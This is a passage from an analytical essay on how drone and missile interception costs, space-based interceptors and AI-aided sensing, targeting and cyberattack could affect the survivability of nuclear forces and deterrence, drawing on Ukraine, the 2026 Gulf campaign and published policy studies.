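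Decoys worsen the defender's position. About a third of the aircraft in Russia's mass attacks are foam-and-plywood decoys meant to use up interceptors and overload sensors. Syrskyi's total covers drones of various types, so some of the 1,500 may have been decoys. If a third were, and the crews could not tell them from real weapons, Ukraine destroyed 1.5 targets for every real weapon. E would then approach one even with cheap interceptors.

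The cost of shooting down a drone also includes detection, crews and maintenance. *Дешевый дрон не означает дешевое сбитие*, an article on the Ukrainian business site Delo.ua, gives a hypothetical example in which a unit uses 200 interceptor drones at $10,000 each to destroy 100 of the newer jet-powered Shaheds. The unit spends another $400,000 on running costs, so each kill costs $24,000. If it used small missiles at $20,000 each and needed as many of them, each kill would cost $44,000, but a missile that hits the first time is cheaper than three interceptor drones.

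The price of the Shahed is uncertain. The makers of the Sting, a widely used Ukrainian interceptor, put a Russian attack drone at around $70,000, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Sting interceptors destroyed more than 15,000 Russian drones in one year*. The company has a reason to prefer a high figure because it uses that figure to calculate the losses it has inflicted. Even a favourable ratio may not be enough for Ukraine, whose economy is about a tenth the size of Russia's. If each side could spend in proportion to its economy, Ukraine would need an E of about 0.1 or lower to keep pace, which is lower than any figure in the table. Help from its partners makes up part of the difference.

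### The Gulf campaign of 2026

A defender can also run out of interceptors long before it runs out of money. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and Arab states that host American forces. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Iran launched over 500 ballistic missiles and nearly 2,000 drones in the first week.

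War on the Rocks reports that Gulf defences used over 1,000 Patriot interceptors in the first ten days, out of regional stocks of 1,800 to 2,300. Ukrainian advisers in the region said crews were firing several of their best missiles at single drones, without sorting the threats or rationing the interceptors. At the rate of those ten days, the stocks would have lasted 18 to 23 days, and the 620 Patriot interceptors that Lockheed Martin made in all of 2025 would have lasted about six. No amount of money could have closed the gap between use and supply within the campaign, so the stock and the rate of production mattered more than the price.

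Kuwait's deputy air-defence chief, Colonel Sabah Al Sabah, told a London conference that his forces had stopped every missile in the first wave of almost 100, but that 283 Shahed drones followed. He said that Iran designed its drone salvos to saturate Kuwait's sensors and use up its interceptors, as reported in The National's *'Red Status. Possible incoming'* (2026). A drone that draws a Patriot interceptor helps the attacker even if it never reaches its target, because the defender cannot fire the same interceptor at a ballistic missile. Over 40 days of attacks, some weapons got through and hit Kuwait's airport, military bases and fuel stores.

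*The Eroding Shield* (2026), by JINSA, a Washington institute that favours close military ties with Israel, found that Iran's drones had scored more than twice as many hits as its missiles. Iran also struck major radars and their links to the interceptor batteries. Such attacks raise n, because crews with poorer tracking data need more shots, but a price comparison would not show this effect.

By mid-July American forces had used about 1,700 Patriots and more than 200 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at greater heights, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Yeni Şafak's *US expends 70+ interceptors in single Iranian strike on Jordan*. The Pentagon called reports of depletion completely false, although its own inspector general described "strategic inventory shortfalls". A separate CSIS estimate, relayed in the Iranian Mehr News Agency's *إنذار باقتراب نفاد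 مخزونات الدفاع الجوي لدول الخليج الفارسي يقرع أبواب المنطقة*, supports the inspector general. It puts the American stock at about 2,330 Patriots before the war and 759 by the end of July. That drop of 1,571 is roughly consistent with the Journal's figure, since the Pentagon received only about 20 new Patriots a month. Estimates of Gulf stocks are less consistent. Mehr also cites a Reuters report that Saudi Arabia alone began with 2,800 Patriots, which is more than War on the Rocks gives for the whole region.

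The shortage spread to other countries. The United States moved interceptors from South Korea, and Reuters' *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) describes European governments keeping missiles that Ukraine urgently wanted. In October, the US State Department approved a possible sale of 500 Patriots to Ukraine, but deliveries might not begin until late 2030. On 7 November, Ukraine shot down four of 36 Russian ballistic missiles, and Zelenskyy blamed the lack of Patriots.

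The Gulf states had good reason to fire expensive missiles at cheap drones. Semafor notes that successful attacks on power or desalination plants could have made the region effectively uninhabitable. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, whom Semafor cites, estimated that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) spent $20 to $28 on shooting down drones for each dollar Iran spent on them. By 23 March the UAE claimed to have stopped 1,789 drones. If each drone cost Iran $35,000, Grieco's ratio implies that stopping them cost the UAE between $1.3 billion and $1.8 billion.

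A defender can compare the cost of a defence with the damage it is expected to prevent. In an example from Delo.ua's *Реактивные "Шахеды" изменяют цену защиты*, a hit would do $2 million of damage, and another layer of defence would lower the chance of a hit from 20 to 15 percent. The layer would prevent an expected $100,000 of damage per attack, so it is worth having if it costs less than that, whatever the attacker paid. Costlow's point about value therefore holds for the decision to fire, but the defender's ability to keep firing depends on E and on the stocks.

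### AI guidance or cheap manufacture

AI contributed very little to the fall in cost per shot from over $3 million to a few thousand dollars. The head of drone operations in Lazar's Group, one of Ukraine's most effective interceptor units, told Military Times that his pilots "mostly operate manually" because the AI features sometimes do not work. The improvement he most wanted was better radar. The makers of the Sting attribute part of its success to remote control, which lets skilled pilots work far from the launch site.

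The savings came from cheap parts, large production runs and an easier task. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025. Stephen N R reports in *Iran war's new defence lesson* that the American company Powerus based its $5,000 Guardian on Ukrainian technology and designed it for simple assembly from commercial microchips and GPS modules. The Guardian cannot stop a ballistic missile. Much of the price difference between a Patriot and an interceptor drone comes from Patriot capabilities that are not needed against slow drones.

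No published figures divide the saving between AI and manufacture, but the February figures put an upper limit on the saving from better guidance. Replacing a $3 million missile with a $5,000 drone cut the cost of a shot by a factor of 600. Perfect guidance would reduce sorties per kill from 4.2 to one, cutting the cost of a kill by a factor of 4.2 at most. This limit does not account for the value of AI to a force that is short of pilots, or against faster targets that human pilots can hardly catch. AI may become more important in those cases, but the largest observed change in the cost of air defence in these wars happened mostly without it.

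### Pimpale's argument

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects AI to change the cost of nuclear warfare much more. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he claims that disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He argues that AI will automate most of the intellectual work in aerospace engineering, and that this work accounts for most of the cost of weapons. AI could therefore cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. Only a state with a large lead in AI would get this saving. It could then afford precise missiles, satellites that search for submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space, while its rival would still pay the old price for each new silo.

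He expects AI to automate the work because its abilities have grown at similar rates in many fields and AI companies are moving into engineering. He also cites an index that places aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. Exposure indicates that AI could assist with the work, but it doesn't show that AI will make the product cheaper.

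The claim about costs is easier to check, because Pimpale gives spending figures for two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development take 28 to 48 percent of spending, overheads such as legal and financial work 21 to 22 percent, and production 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research and overhead work at no cost, it would eliminate 49 percent of spending at one company and about 69 percent at the other, a two- to threefold saving. For a tenfold saving, production costs would also have to fall by about 80 percent at one company and 70 percent at the other. If AI cut research and overheads by only 90 percent, production costs would have to fall by 90 percent as well.

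Pimpale's partial answer is that production includes some engineering work and many bought components, whose prices cover the suppliers' own research. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may be worth a few thousand. If half of production spending goes on components, the suppliers have the same cost structure as their customer, and AI eliminates their research and overheads too, the total saving rises to between 2.6-fold and 4.9-fold. A tenfold saving would still require large savings on materials, factory work and physical testing, though Pimpale says his forecast needs no progress in robotics.

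His illustration depends on a hundredfold saving. He imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million, so E is ten, and then supposes that AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000. A tenfold saving would cut it only to $1 million, where E is one and neither side gains by spending more. With the two- to threefold saving, E would still be between three and five.

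A state also pays for research only once, whereas Nitze's requirement concerns the price of the next interceptor. The Next Generation Interceptor is an American weapon meant to stop North Korean missiles. The Arms Control Association's *New ICBM Interceptor to Cost $18 Billion* reports that the Pentagon's cost office puts the average at $498 million for each of 31 interceptors, including development. Buying the 21 operational ones accounts for only $2.3 billion, or about $110 million each. Free research would therefore greatly reduce the cost per interceptor in a small programme like this one, but it would do much less for a constellation of tens of thousands, where the research cost is spread over many more units.

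The assumption that only one side benefits is also doubtful. Cheap interceptor designs spread from Ukraine to Florida, and Powerus has already found a partner to build them near Mumbai. A rival might copy a weapon that AI helped to design or, as AI models get cheaper, buy ones good enough to design its own. Pimpale's argument requires the leading state to keep its advantage long enough to finish several enormous construction projects.

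### Interceptors in space

The United States is already trying to build part of what Pimpale describes. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, to protect against attacks by major powers as well as weaker states. The CBO estimates that a system of the kind he ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts his version at $185 billion over ten years. He told lawmakers that outside groups multiply the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

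These figures describe different systems. CBO's David Mosher told a Senate hearing in September that his office had not estimated the cost of the Pentagon's design, as MeriTalk's *Sen King* reports, and the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute compared several possible designs and estimated costs from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Interceptors in space are the main reason for the high totals in both his estimates and CBO's.

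CBO's version has 7,800 space-based interceptors, at an average of $22 million each, and can engage only ten ICBMs at once. An interceptor must reach a missile during the three to five minutes that the missile's engines are burning, so it must already be nearby, in a low orbit. Satellites in low orbits keep moving relative to the ground, and at any moment most of them are too far from the launch site. To keep 20 within reach, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles, the United States would need thousands in orbit. Air resistance brings each one down after about five years, so the United States would have to buy nearly 1,600 replacements a year, at a cost of about $35 billion.

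That is 780 satellites for each missile. If the number of satellites grows in proportion to the number of missiles a rival can launch at once, the United States must spend about $17 billion on satellites for each extra ICBM, and the same again five years later. The table applies Pimpale's savings to this figure.

| Price of one satellite | Cost per ICBM | To engage 30 ICBMs | To engage 300 ICBMs |
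|---|---|---|---|
| $22 million (CBO) | $17.2 billion | $515 billion | $5.1 trillion |
| $7.3 million (threefold saving) | $5.7 billion | $172 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| $2.2 million (tenfold saving) | $1.7 billion | $51 billion | $515 billion |

*Cost of the first set of satellites, which would last about five years.*

A tenfold saving would thus make a large constellation affordable but not cost-effective at the margin. If an ICBM costs its owner an illustrative $100 million, the saving cuts E from 172 to 17. The price of a satellite would have to drop below about $130,000 before the attacker stopped gaining from extra missiles. These figures assume the missiles leave at the same time from the same region. Launches spread over hours or across the world would be easier to intercept, because different satellites would be within reach of different missiles.

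The table also shows where Pimpale's argument is strongest. The United States would need 23,400 satellites to engage 30 missiles, which fits his "tens of thousands", and if their cost fell tenfold they would cost about as much as a year of current American spending on missile defence. But a rival with 300 missiles would have only 30 left after a counterforce strike that destroyed nine-tenths of them. His argument therefore depends more on whether the attacker can find and destroy those missiles than on the price of interceptors.

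Cheaper rocket launches have already greatly reduced the estimated cost of space-based missile defence. C4ISRNET's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) reports on a letter in which CBO found that they could cut older estimates for a space-based layer by up to 40 percent. CBO also warned in the letter that growing threats would require many more interceptors. Launch now accounts for less than 5 percent of its estimate for that layer, so future savings must come from the satellites themselves. Early estimates for a mass-produced interceptor range from $5 million to $20 million, according to Finance.ua's *«Золотий купол» Трампа*, and Guetlein has said that he will award no further contracts unless the technology becomes cheaper.

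### How long a cost advantage lasts

The Shahed's advantage over expensive missiles lasted about three years in Ukraine. Russia began its mass attacks in 2022. Over the next two years, mobile crews and German-made anti-aircraft guns, whose shells cost about €560 each, brought down some of the drones. Interceptor drones reached Ukrainian units in large numbers only towards the end of 2025. The share of Russian drones that Ukraine stopped then rose from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March 2026 (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*).

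Ukraine's new advantage lasted about half a year. Russia launched around 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and they were too fast for most of the existing interceptors. Ukraine had to use fighter aircraft against them, at far greater cost. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) show in *A war of drones* that the gap between launches and interceptions widened from June, and they blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to see the change coming. Ukraine shot down 55 percent of the jet drones in September (Zoria, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, 2026). In October it shot down 66 percent of them, while still stopping 89 percent of ordinary drones.

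Nobody can yet say which side the new balance favours. Delo.ua's projection for 2027 assumes that Ukraine will destroy about 58,000 long-range drones and 600 missiles, using two munitions for each. This would cost $2.3 billion to $3.1 billion, excluding the missiles needed against ballistic attacks. If a Russian drone costs $70,000, the destroyed drones would be worth about $4.1 billion, and E would be roughly 0.6 to 0.8. At $35,000 each, they would be worth half as much, and E would be 1.1 to 1.5. Zelenskyy says that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027, so the number of weapons may be much higher than Delo.ua assumes.

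The Gulf campaign gave the Shahed a second period of advantage, against defenders who had not adopted Ukraine's interceptor drones. Once the attacks began, the US Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptors in eight days, at $15,000 each, according to Livingstone (2026), in *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything*. The order cost less than 65 Patriot missiles, and American forces have since used Merops against Iranian Shaheds. The Army could move this fast because Merops had been in service in Ukraine since June 2024. Response time, L, is short when someone else has already developed the counter and built a factory for it. For defence against ballistic missiles, no cheaper interceptor is ready to buy. Lockheed Martin plans one at about half the price of a Patriot, but does not expect to test it until 2028.

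Space interceptors would take longer to produce an advantage, and rivals can see them being developed. Twelve companies have passed the first ground tests, and flight tests begin in 2027. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that Guetlein plans to have a first stage working by 2028, built from existing weapons to guard against an attack on the country's leaders or a strike by a weak state. A second stage with newer technology is due by 2035, if Congress pays for it. Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reports that Guetlein has also told Congress the final design might leave out space interceptors because of their cost. Russia and China therefore have years to add missiles or decoys. Any advantage the United States did gain would last only as long as Congress kept paying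 for a new constellation every five years.

The advantage Pimpale describes would end when the rival's own AI became good enough to lower its costs. A state that reached that point three years after the leader would face higher prices for three years, less time than most of the projects he describes would take to build. The leader would benefit most from savings it could use immediately, in factories already running and on weapons already designed, but savings on research would do little to reduce those production costs.

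## Changes in survivability: finding and disabling nuclear forces

Each kind of nuclear force has its own way of surviving an attack. A silo's concrete and steel protect its missile unless a warhead explodes very close. Mobile launchers, trucks that carry and fire missiles, survive by moving before an attacker can act on what he has seen. Submarines survive by staying hidden. Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, so they rely on dispersal to many airfields and on crews who can take off at short notice. An attacker who wants to bring s in the retaliation relation close to zero has to defeat every method his opponent uses at about the same time. AI could help him combine data from many sensors, follow moving targets and guide weapons.

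### Lieber and Press on hardness

The best-known argument that technology is undoing these protections predates the current generation of AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the American political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argued that states can no longer count on their arsenals surviving a first strike. States had relied on hardening, concealment, and redundancy, meaning large and varied forces. Lieber and Press claimed that accurate weapons defeat hardening, better sensors erode concealment, and arms cuts since the Cold War have reduced redundancy. They used unclassified models to estimate what an attack on silos would achieve, and a geographic analysis to estimate how much of North Korea's road network sensors could watch.

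The standard formula for a warhead aimed at a silo is:

P = r × (1 − 0.5^((L / CEP)²))

P is the chance of destroying the silo, and r is the chance that the missile and warhead work. L is the greatest distance at which the explosion destroys the silo. CEP, or circular error probable, is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. If L equals the CEP, a warhead that works has a 50 percent chance of destroying the silo. Halving the CEP raises that chance to 94 percent. Getting the same result from a bigger explosion would require eight times the yield, because L grows only with the cube root of the yield.

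Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, puts the circular error probable of the American Minuteman III missile at 183 metres in 1985 and about 120 metres now. Two of its warheads had a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and would have about a 96 percent chance today, which corresponds to 54 and 80 percent for a single warhead. Submarine-launched missiles have improved more. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a brief by Lieber and Press on their own article, one submarine warhead had a 9 percent chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance today. The brief concludes that a plausible strike could eliminate 200 silos. Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017), which reported on the article before it appeared, puts the modern submarine warhead's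 chance at 80 percent.

The difference between 80 and 90 percent is more important than it looks:

| Chance per warhead | Warheads per silo | Expected survivors of 200 silos | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 2 | 42 | practically zero |
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 80% | 3 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 90% | 2 | 2 | 13% |
| 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 82% |

*Calculated on the assumption that each warhead succeeds or fails independently.*

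Until recently, attackers could not count on using a third warhead against the same target. A warhead that missed still exploded, and its blast could destroy or deflect the next one, an effect called fratricide. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88* that with accurate weapons, some warheads will fail in flight but almost none will miss, so another can safely follow.

Assuming that missiles fail independently favours the attacker, because a shared fault in guidance or fuzing could spare dozens of silos at once. Nobody has tested this by firing hundreds of missiles at hardened targets. The defender might also launch its missiles before the warheads arrive. Even so, hardening protects silos much less than it did in 1985. AI had little to do with this change, which Press attributes to better gyroscopes, accelerometers and image matching, and to a new fuze that adjusts the height of the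 explosion. AI might instead change the safety of forces that rely on concealment, and a state with vulnerable silos has to depend more heavily on those forces.

### Mobile launchers

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled greatly to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Sensors are much better now. *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat* (Townsend, 2021) expected satellites to observe military forces anywhere in near real time. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Pimpale) claims that a state could already build a constellation of radar satellites that could track trucks continuously across a whole country, even at night and through cloud. The United States plans to begin launching such a system in 2028.

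AI is well suited to recognising missile launchers in large numbers of images, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*. American satellites and aircraft probably collect more data than analysts can review, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so anyone can get pictures to train a model on.

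How much faster analysis would help depends on what else takes time. A launcher that drives at speed v for a time t after its last sighting can be anywhere within an area of at most πv²t². Suppose it drives at 40 km/h, a satellite passes every five minutes, analysts need 25 minutes to find the launcher in the image, and the attacking missile flies for 20 minutes. The launcher then has 50 minutes to move, and the attacker must cover about 3,500 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys launchers within three kilometres, he needs at least 123 warheads. An AI system that does the analysis in one minute cuts the area to about 940 square kilometres and the warheads to 33. Even instant analysis and constant observation would leave the 20 minutes of flight, and with them 560 square kilometres and 20 warheads for one truck. (The numbers are invented, and a launcher confined to roads would have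 fewer places to go.)

The attacker could remove most of what is left by correcting the missile's course in flight. But according to Press, American nuclear weapons generally do not accept external guidance signals, because an enemy could jam the signals or use the connection to corrupt the weapon. Conventional missiles and drones can accept them, so they may threaten launchers more than nuclear missiles do.

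Speed helps the defender for the same reason, since a launcher that drives twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official and Winter-Levy's co-author, lists other simple remedies, including netting over roads, decoy vehicles and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites. Pimpale agrees that a state could cover its patrol routes with radar-blocking mesh within months. But he adds that if the attacker's sensors kept improving, the defender would end up building sealed tunnels and special roads, turning a cheap mobile force into an expensive fixed one.

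Ludvik points out that Lieber and Press admit in a footnote that their results for North Korea do not carry over to countries as large as Russia and China. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on North Korea's weapons, told Inside Science that he doubted even the Korean case, because the United States would have to combine a huge amount of data very reliably and deliver it in time for someone to act. Nine years of progress in AI have weakened that objection as it applies to analyzing the data, but much less as it applies to delivering it and deciding to fire.

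All this concerns mobile launchers that have left their bases. In peacetime, Russia and China keep most of theirs in garrisons, where they are as easy to find as silos and much easier to destroy. A state that begins to doubt its other forces would survive an attack can send its mobile launchers out on patrol, which protects them better but makes accidents and false alarms more likely.

### Six submarines

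States usually rely on submarines to offset the vulnerability of their land-based nuclear forces. Suppose a state has six submarines at sea, one surviving submarine is enough to deter, and the enemy has a 50 percent chance of finding and sinking each. If the chances are independent, the probability that the enemy sinks all six is 0.5⁶, or one in 64, and the probability that at least one survives is 98.4 percent.

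Now add a 10 percent chance that the enemy has made a breakthrough that exposes every boat. With n boats, a chance p of losing each by ordinary means and a chance q of a breakthrough, the probability that at least one survives is:

S = (1 − q) × (1 − pⁿ)

For six boats, the chance that at least one survives falls to 0.9 × 0.984, or 88.6 percent. The chance of losing the whole force rises from 1.6 to 11.4 percent, about sevenfold.

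| Boats at sea | No breakthrough possible | 10% chance of a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67.5% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 88.6% |
| 12 | 99.98% | 89.98% |

*Chance that at least one boat survives, if the enemy has a 50% chance of finding each by ordinary means.*

Adding submarines helps little if one method of detection can find them all. Going from six submarines to twelve raises the chance that something survives by 1.4 percentage points, and no fleet, however large, raises it above 90 percent. Adding a different kind of force, such as mobile missiles, helps more. If the enemy has an independent 50 percent chance of destroying all the missiles, the chance that something survives rises from 88.6 to 94.3 percent. Press recommends a mixture of hardened and mobile forces for this reason.

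The breakthrough raises the risk to any single boat only from 50 to 55 percent, so an analyst who studies boats one at a time could easily miss the danger. If he treated the boats as independent, each with a 55 percent risk, he would calculate a 97.2 percent chance that at least one survives, when the true figure is 88.6 percent.

The 10 percent also reflects the defender's uncertainty about whether the enemy has made a breakthrough. The enemy knows whether he has. If he has made one and believes it works, he expects no survivors. As Wohlstetter argued, deterrence depends on the attacker's doubts, so the defender's average of 88.6 percent would not restrain him. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because the safest part of a force can become the most vulnerable without any sign of the change.

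During the Cold War, the United States laid networks of underwater microphones across the routes that Soviet submarines used, then sent aircraft and attack submarines to find and follow them. The Belfer Center brief states that in some periods the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. The Soviet leadership often did not know how exposed its boats were. Ludvik accepts this history but objects that it shows only that submarines were once vulnerable and could be again, which doesn't establish how vulnerable they are now. Outside researchers can't settle the matter because current data are secret. The American advantage may well be gone. Pimpale quotes a retired naval intelligence officer who said in 2018 that the United States could not count on finding even China's relatively noisy missile submarines when a crisis began.

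### What physics allows at sea

Seawater blocks radio waves almost completely, so most sensors that work on land are useless against a submerged submarine. Sound travels well in water, and navies still find submarines mainly by listening for them with passive sonar. Background noise in the sea limits this method, and merchant shipping is adding to that noise. A more sensitive microphone also picks up more of the noise. Better processing can detect a fainter signal within it, and AI can plausibly improve that processing. Where sound spreads in all directions, its strength falls with the square of the distance, so a system that can work with a quarter of the signal has twice the range, but a submarine that becomes four times quieter cancels the gain.

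Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find a boat that makes no sound. Pimpale puts its range at roughly 50 to 100 kilometres and notes that the pulse reveals the searching ship's position.

Magnetic detectors sense the steel in a submarine's hull. The signal falls with the cube of the distance, so a detector must be eight times as sensitive to double its range. Ordinary detectors have a range of a few hundred metres. Superconducting ones are several orders of magnitude more sensitive, but a Chinese superconducting detector, which Pimpale dates to 2017, had a range of only about six kilometres.

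These ranges are small compared with the ocean. A missile submarine on patrol may have tens of millions of square miles to hide in. The table uses ten million (about 26 million square kilometres) and compares this with a bastion, a defended area near the owner's coast like those where Russian and Chinese submarines patrol.

| Sensor | Range | Sensors to cover the open ocean | Sensors to cover a bastion of 100,000 km² |
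|---|---|---|---|
| Active sonar | 100 km | 820 | 4 |
| Active sonar | 50 km | 3,300 | 13 |
| Superconducting magnetic detector | 6 km | 230,000 | 880 |
| Ordinary magnetic detector | 0.5 km | 33 million | 127,000 |

*Smallest possible numbers, if every sensor reaches its full range and none overlap. The size of the bastion is invented.*

The physical environment therefore protects American submarines, which patrol the deep ocean, much better than Russian or Chinese ones. But the bastion figures are too favourable to the hunter, because shallow water distorts sound and the hunter's sensors have to survive among the defender's ships and aircraft.

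Satellites could search the whole ocean without first knowing where to look, but their sensors are limited. Radar cannot penetrate water, so it could at most detect the slight disturbance that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, which fades when the submarine goes deeper or slows down. Lasers can penetrate water to a depth of about 200 metres, according to Pimpale, and a Chinese project aims for 500. If very clear water absorbs 2 percent of the light in each metre, an echo from 500 metres would be about 180,000 times weaker than one from 200 metres, because the light travels an extra 600 metres down and back. Clouds block lasers, and sea ice blocks both lasers and radar.

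Pimpale also considers neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor gives off and that no shield can stop. They hardly interact with detectors either, so detectors are often huge, and one of the best-known holds 50,000 tons of water. He is encouraged by a recent experiment that used a three-kilogram target to detect neutrinos from a reactor. But the number of neutrinos reaching a detector falls with the square of the distance, so a detector that works 20 metres from a reactor would need a million times as much material to work equally well at 20 kilometres, or 3,000 tonnes instead of three kilograms. He hopes that certain quantum effects could make the detector far smaller, but concedes that nobody knows whether this is physically possible.

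The most recent specialist study, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar offers a real improvement, though an incremental one. Sanchez sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that are survivable now, a qualification that may exclude the noisier fleets. According to Pimpale, Stefanick (2025) goes further and expects technology over the next 20 years to help missile submarines more than the forces hunting them.

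### Finding a boat and keeping hold of it

Press objects to judging sensors one at a time. The United States found Soviet submarines by studying their habits for years, putting sensors where they had to pass, and practising following them, rather than by relying on a single instrument. A combination of mediocre sensors might again be enough to find submarines.

The objection has force because following a submarine is a different problem from finding one. Suppose a navy has a 5 percent chance each day of finding a particular boat it has lost, so that finding it takes 20 days on average. If the navy loses the boat again after one day, it knows the boat's position on about one day in 21, and the chance of knowing the positions of six boats on the same day is one in 86 million. If an underwater drone could instead trail each boat for 20 days, the navy would know each position half the time. The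 chance of knowing all six at once would then be one in 64, as in the example above, even though the navy's sensors had not improved.

The autonomy of underwater drones may therefore matter more than any advance in sonar, and Pimpale expects AI to help more with autonomy than with the drones' other problems. A drone needs enough power to trail a submarine for weeks, and diesel engines are noisy. Its sensors are small and sit close to its own machinery. The submarine can also lead the drone past friendly ships or sensors that will detect it, a practice the Soviet navy called delousing. No public evidence shows a drone trailing a modern missile submarine for weeks, let alone a fleet of drones trailing all the missile submarines an opponent has at sea.

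Researchers at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, give another reason not to rely too much on known limits. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) observe that AI can make thousands of cheap attempts at a problem if checking an answer is also cheap, and they name the detection of undersea vehicles as such a problem. This seems only half right, because although a program can check a new algorithm against recorded sound in minutes, a navy still has to test it at sea against quiet submarines that are trying to avoid detection, and it cannot arrange such tests with a rival's submarines. The researchers know of no AI breakthrough so far that could undermine American military superiority, but they add that a country that had made one would keep it secret.

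### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russia's nuclear-capable bombers by sending 117 small drones against air bases. Its agents had smuggled the drones into Russia over about 18 months and hidden them in wooden cabins on lorries. The drivers, who apparently did not know what they were carrying, parked near the bases. The cabin roofs then opened by remote control, and the drones flew out. The worst visible damage was at Olenya in the Arctic and at Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

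Drones of this kind usually cost less than $2,000, so the whole batch probably cost less than $250,000. That excludes the lorries, the smuggling and a year and a half of work, for which Ukraine has published no figure. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion of damage. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten, and analysts counting wrecks in satellite images found about the same number destroyed. If ten were destroyed, Ukraine spent no more than about $25,000 on drones for each. Russia no longer builds the two main types it lost, the Tu-95 and the Tu-22M3.

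AI played a supporting role. Pilots in Ukraine steered the drones through Russia's mobile phone network. The SBU said that drones that lost their signal switched to AI and completed a planned route, and Ukrainian accounts describe training the software on old Soviet bombers in a museum. Nobody outside Ukraine has established how many hits depended on AI. The attack depended far more on the smugglers getting within a few kilometres of the runways and on Russia's habit of parking bombers in the open.

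Russia had revised its nuclear doctrine seven months earlier. The new text's conditions for possible nuclear use include an attack on critical military sites that would disrupt Russia's nuclear retaliation. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, and no change in their alert level became public. Russia responded with conventional attacks on Ukrainian cities, including one on the night of 5 June with more than 400 drones and over 40 missiles.

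The retaliation relation plausibly explains Russia's restraint. Bombers carry only a small part of Russia's strategic warheads, and the drones did not hit its silos, mobile launchers or submarines, so the retaliation Russia could deliver hardly changed. Russia was also using the same bombers to launch conventional missiles at Ukraine, so Ukraine had an obvious reason to attack them other than disarming Russia. The restraint is therefore weak evidence about how Russia would react if a nuclear-armed rival attacked its bombers, or if its submarines were attacked.

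The attack also makes the usual protection of bombers less reliable. Dispersing them to more airfields helps against missiles, because the attacker needs more missiles and the aircraft can take off before the missiles arrive. It helps less against drones launched from just outside the fence, because they give minutes of warning at most and each new airfield adds another perimeter to guard. Hardened shelters or simple roofs and nets would help more, and a state can build them faster than a bomber.

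### Command links

An attacker can also try to stop the order to fire instead of attacking the weapons. Pruet and colleagues reported that recent AI models are very good at some kinds of computer attack. Pimpale cites tests by METR, which measures how long a software task AI models can complete. By 2026, models could complete with 80 percent reliability tasks that take a person an hour, and the tests were already becoming too easy for the best models.

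Such results imply that a state with good AI can find software flaws faster and more cheaply. Nuclear command systems contain a lot of old software, which almost certainly has flaws. But in a test, the model has access to the target and can try again after a failure. Many nuclear systems have no connection to the internet, and an attacker may have no copy of the software to study. The Stuxnet worm reached isolated computers, so isolation isn't complete protection. But someone must first get the malicious program inside, using spies or corrupted suppliers, and software tests don't measure the ability to do that.

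The attacker also cannot rehearse safely, because if he probes a command network and its owner notices, the owner will repair the flaw, or may take the intrusion for the start of a war. Lalwani and Winter-Levy nevertheless consider cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken retaliation, mainly because it could delay the order to retaliate long enough for other weapons to find launchers and submarines. Delay is less useful against a state that has planned for losing contact with its leaders. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to pass on launch authority after an attack on its leaders.

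### Whether deterrence holds

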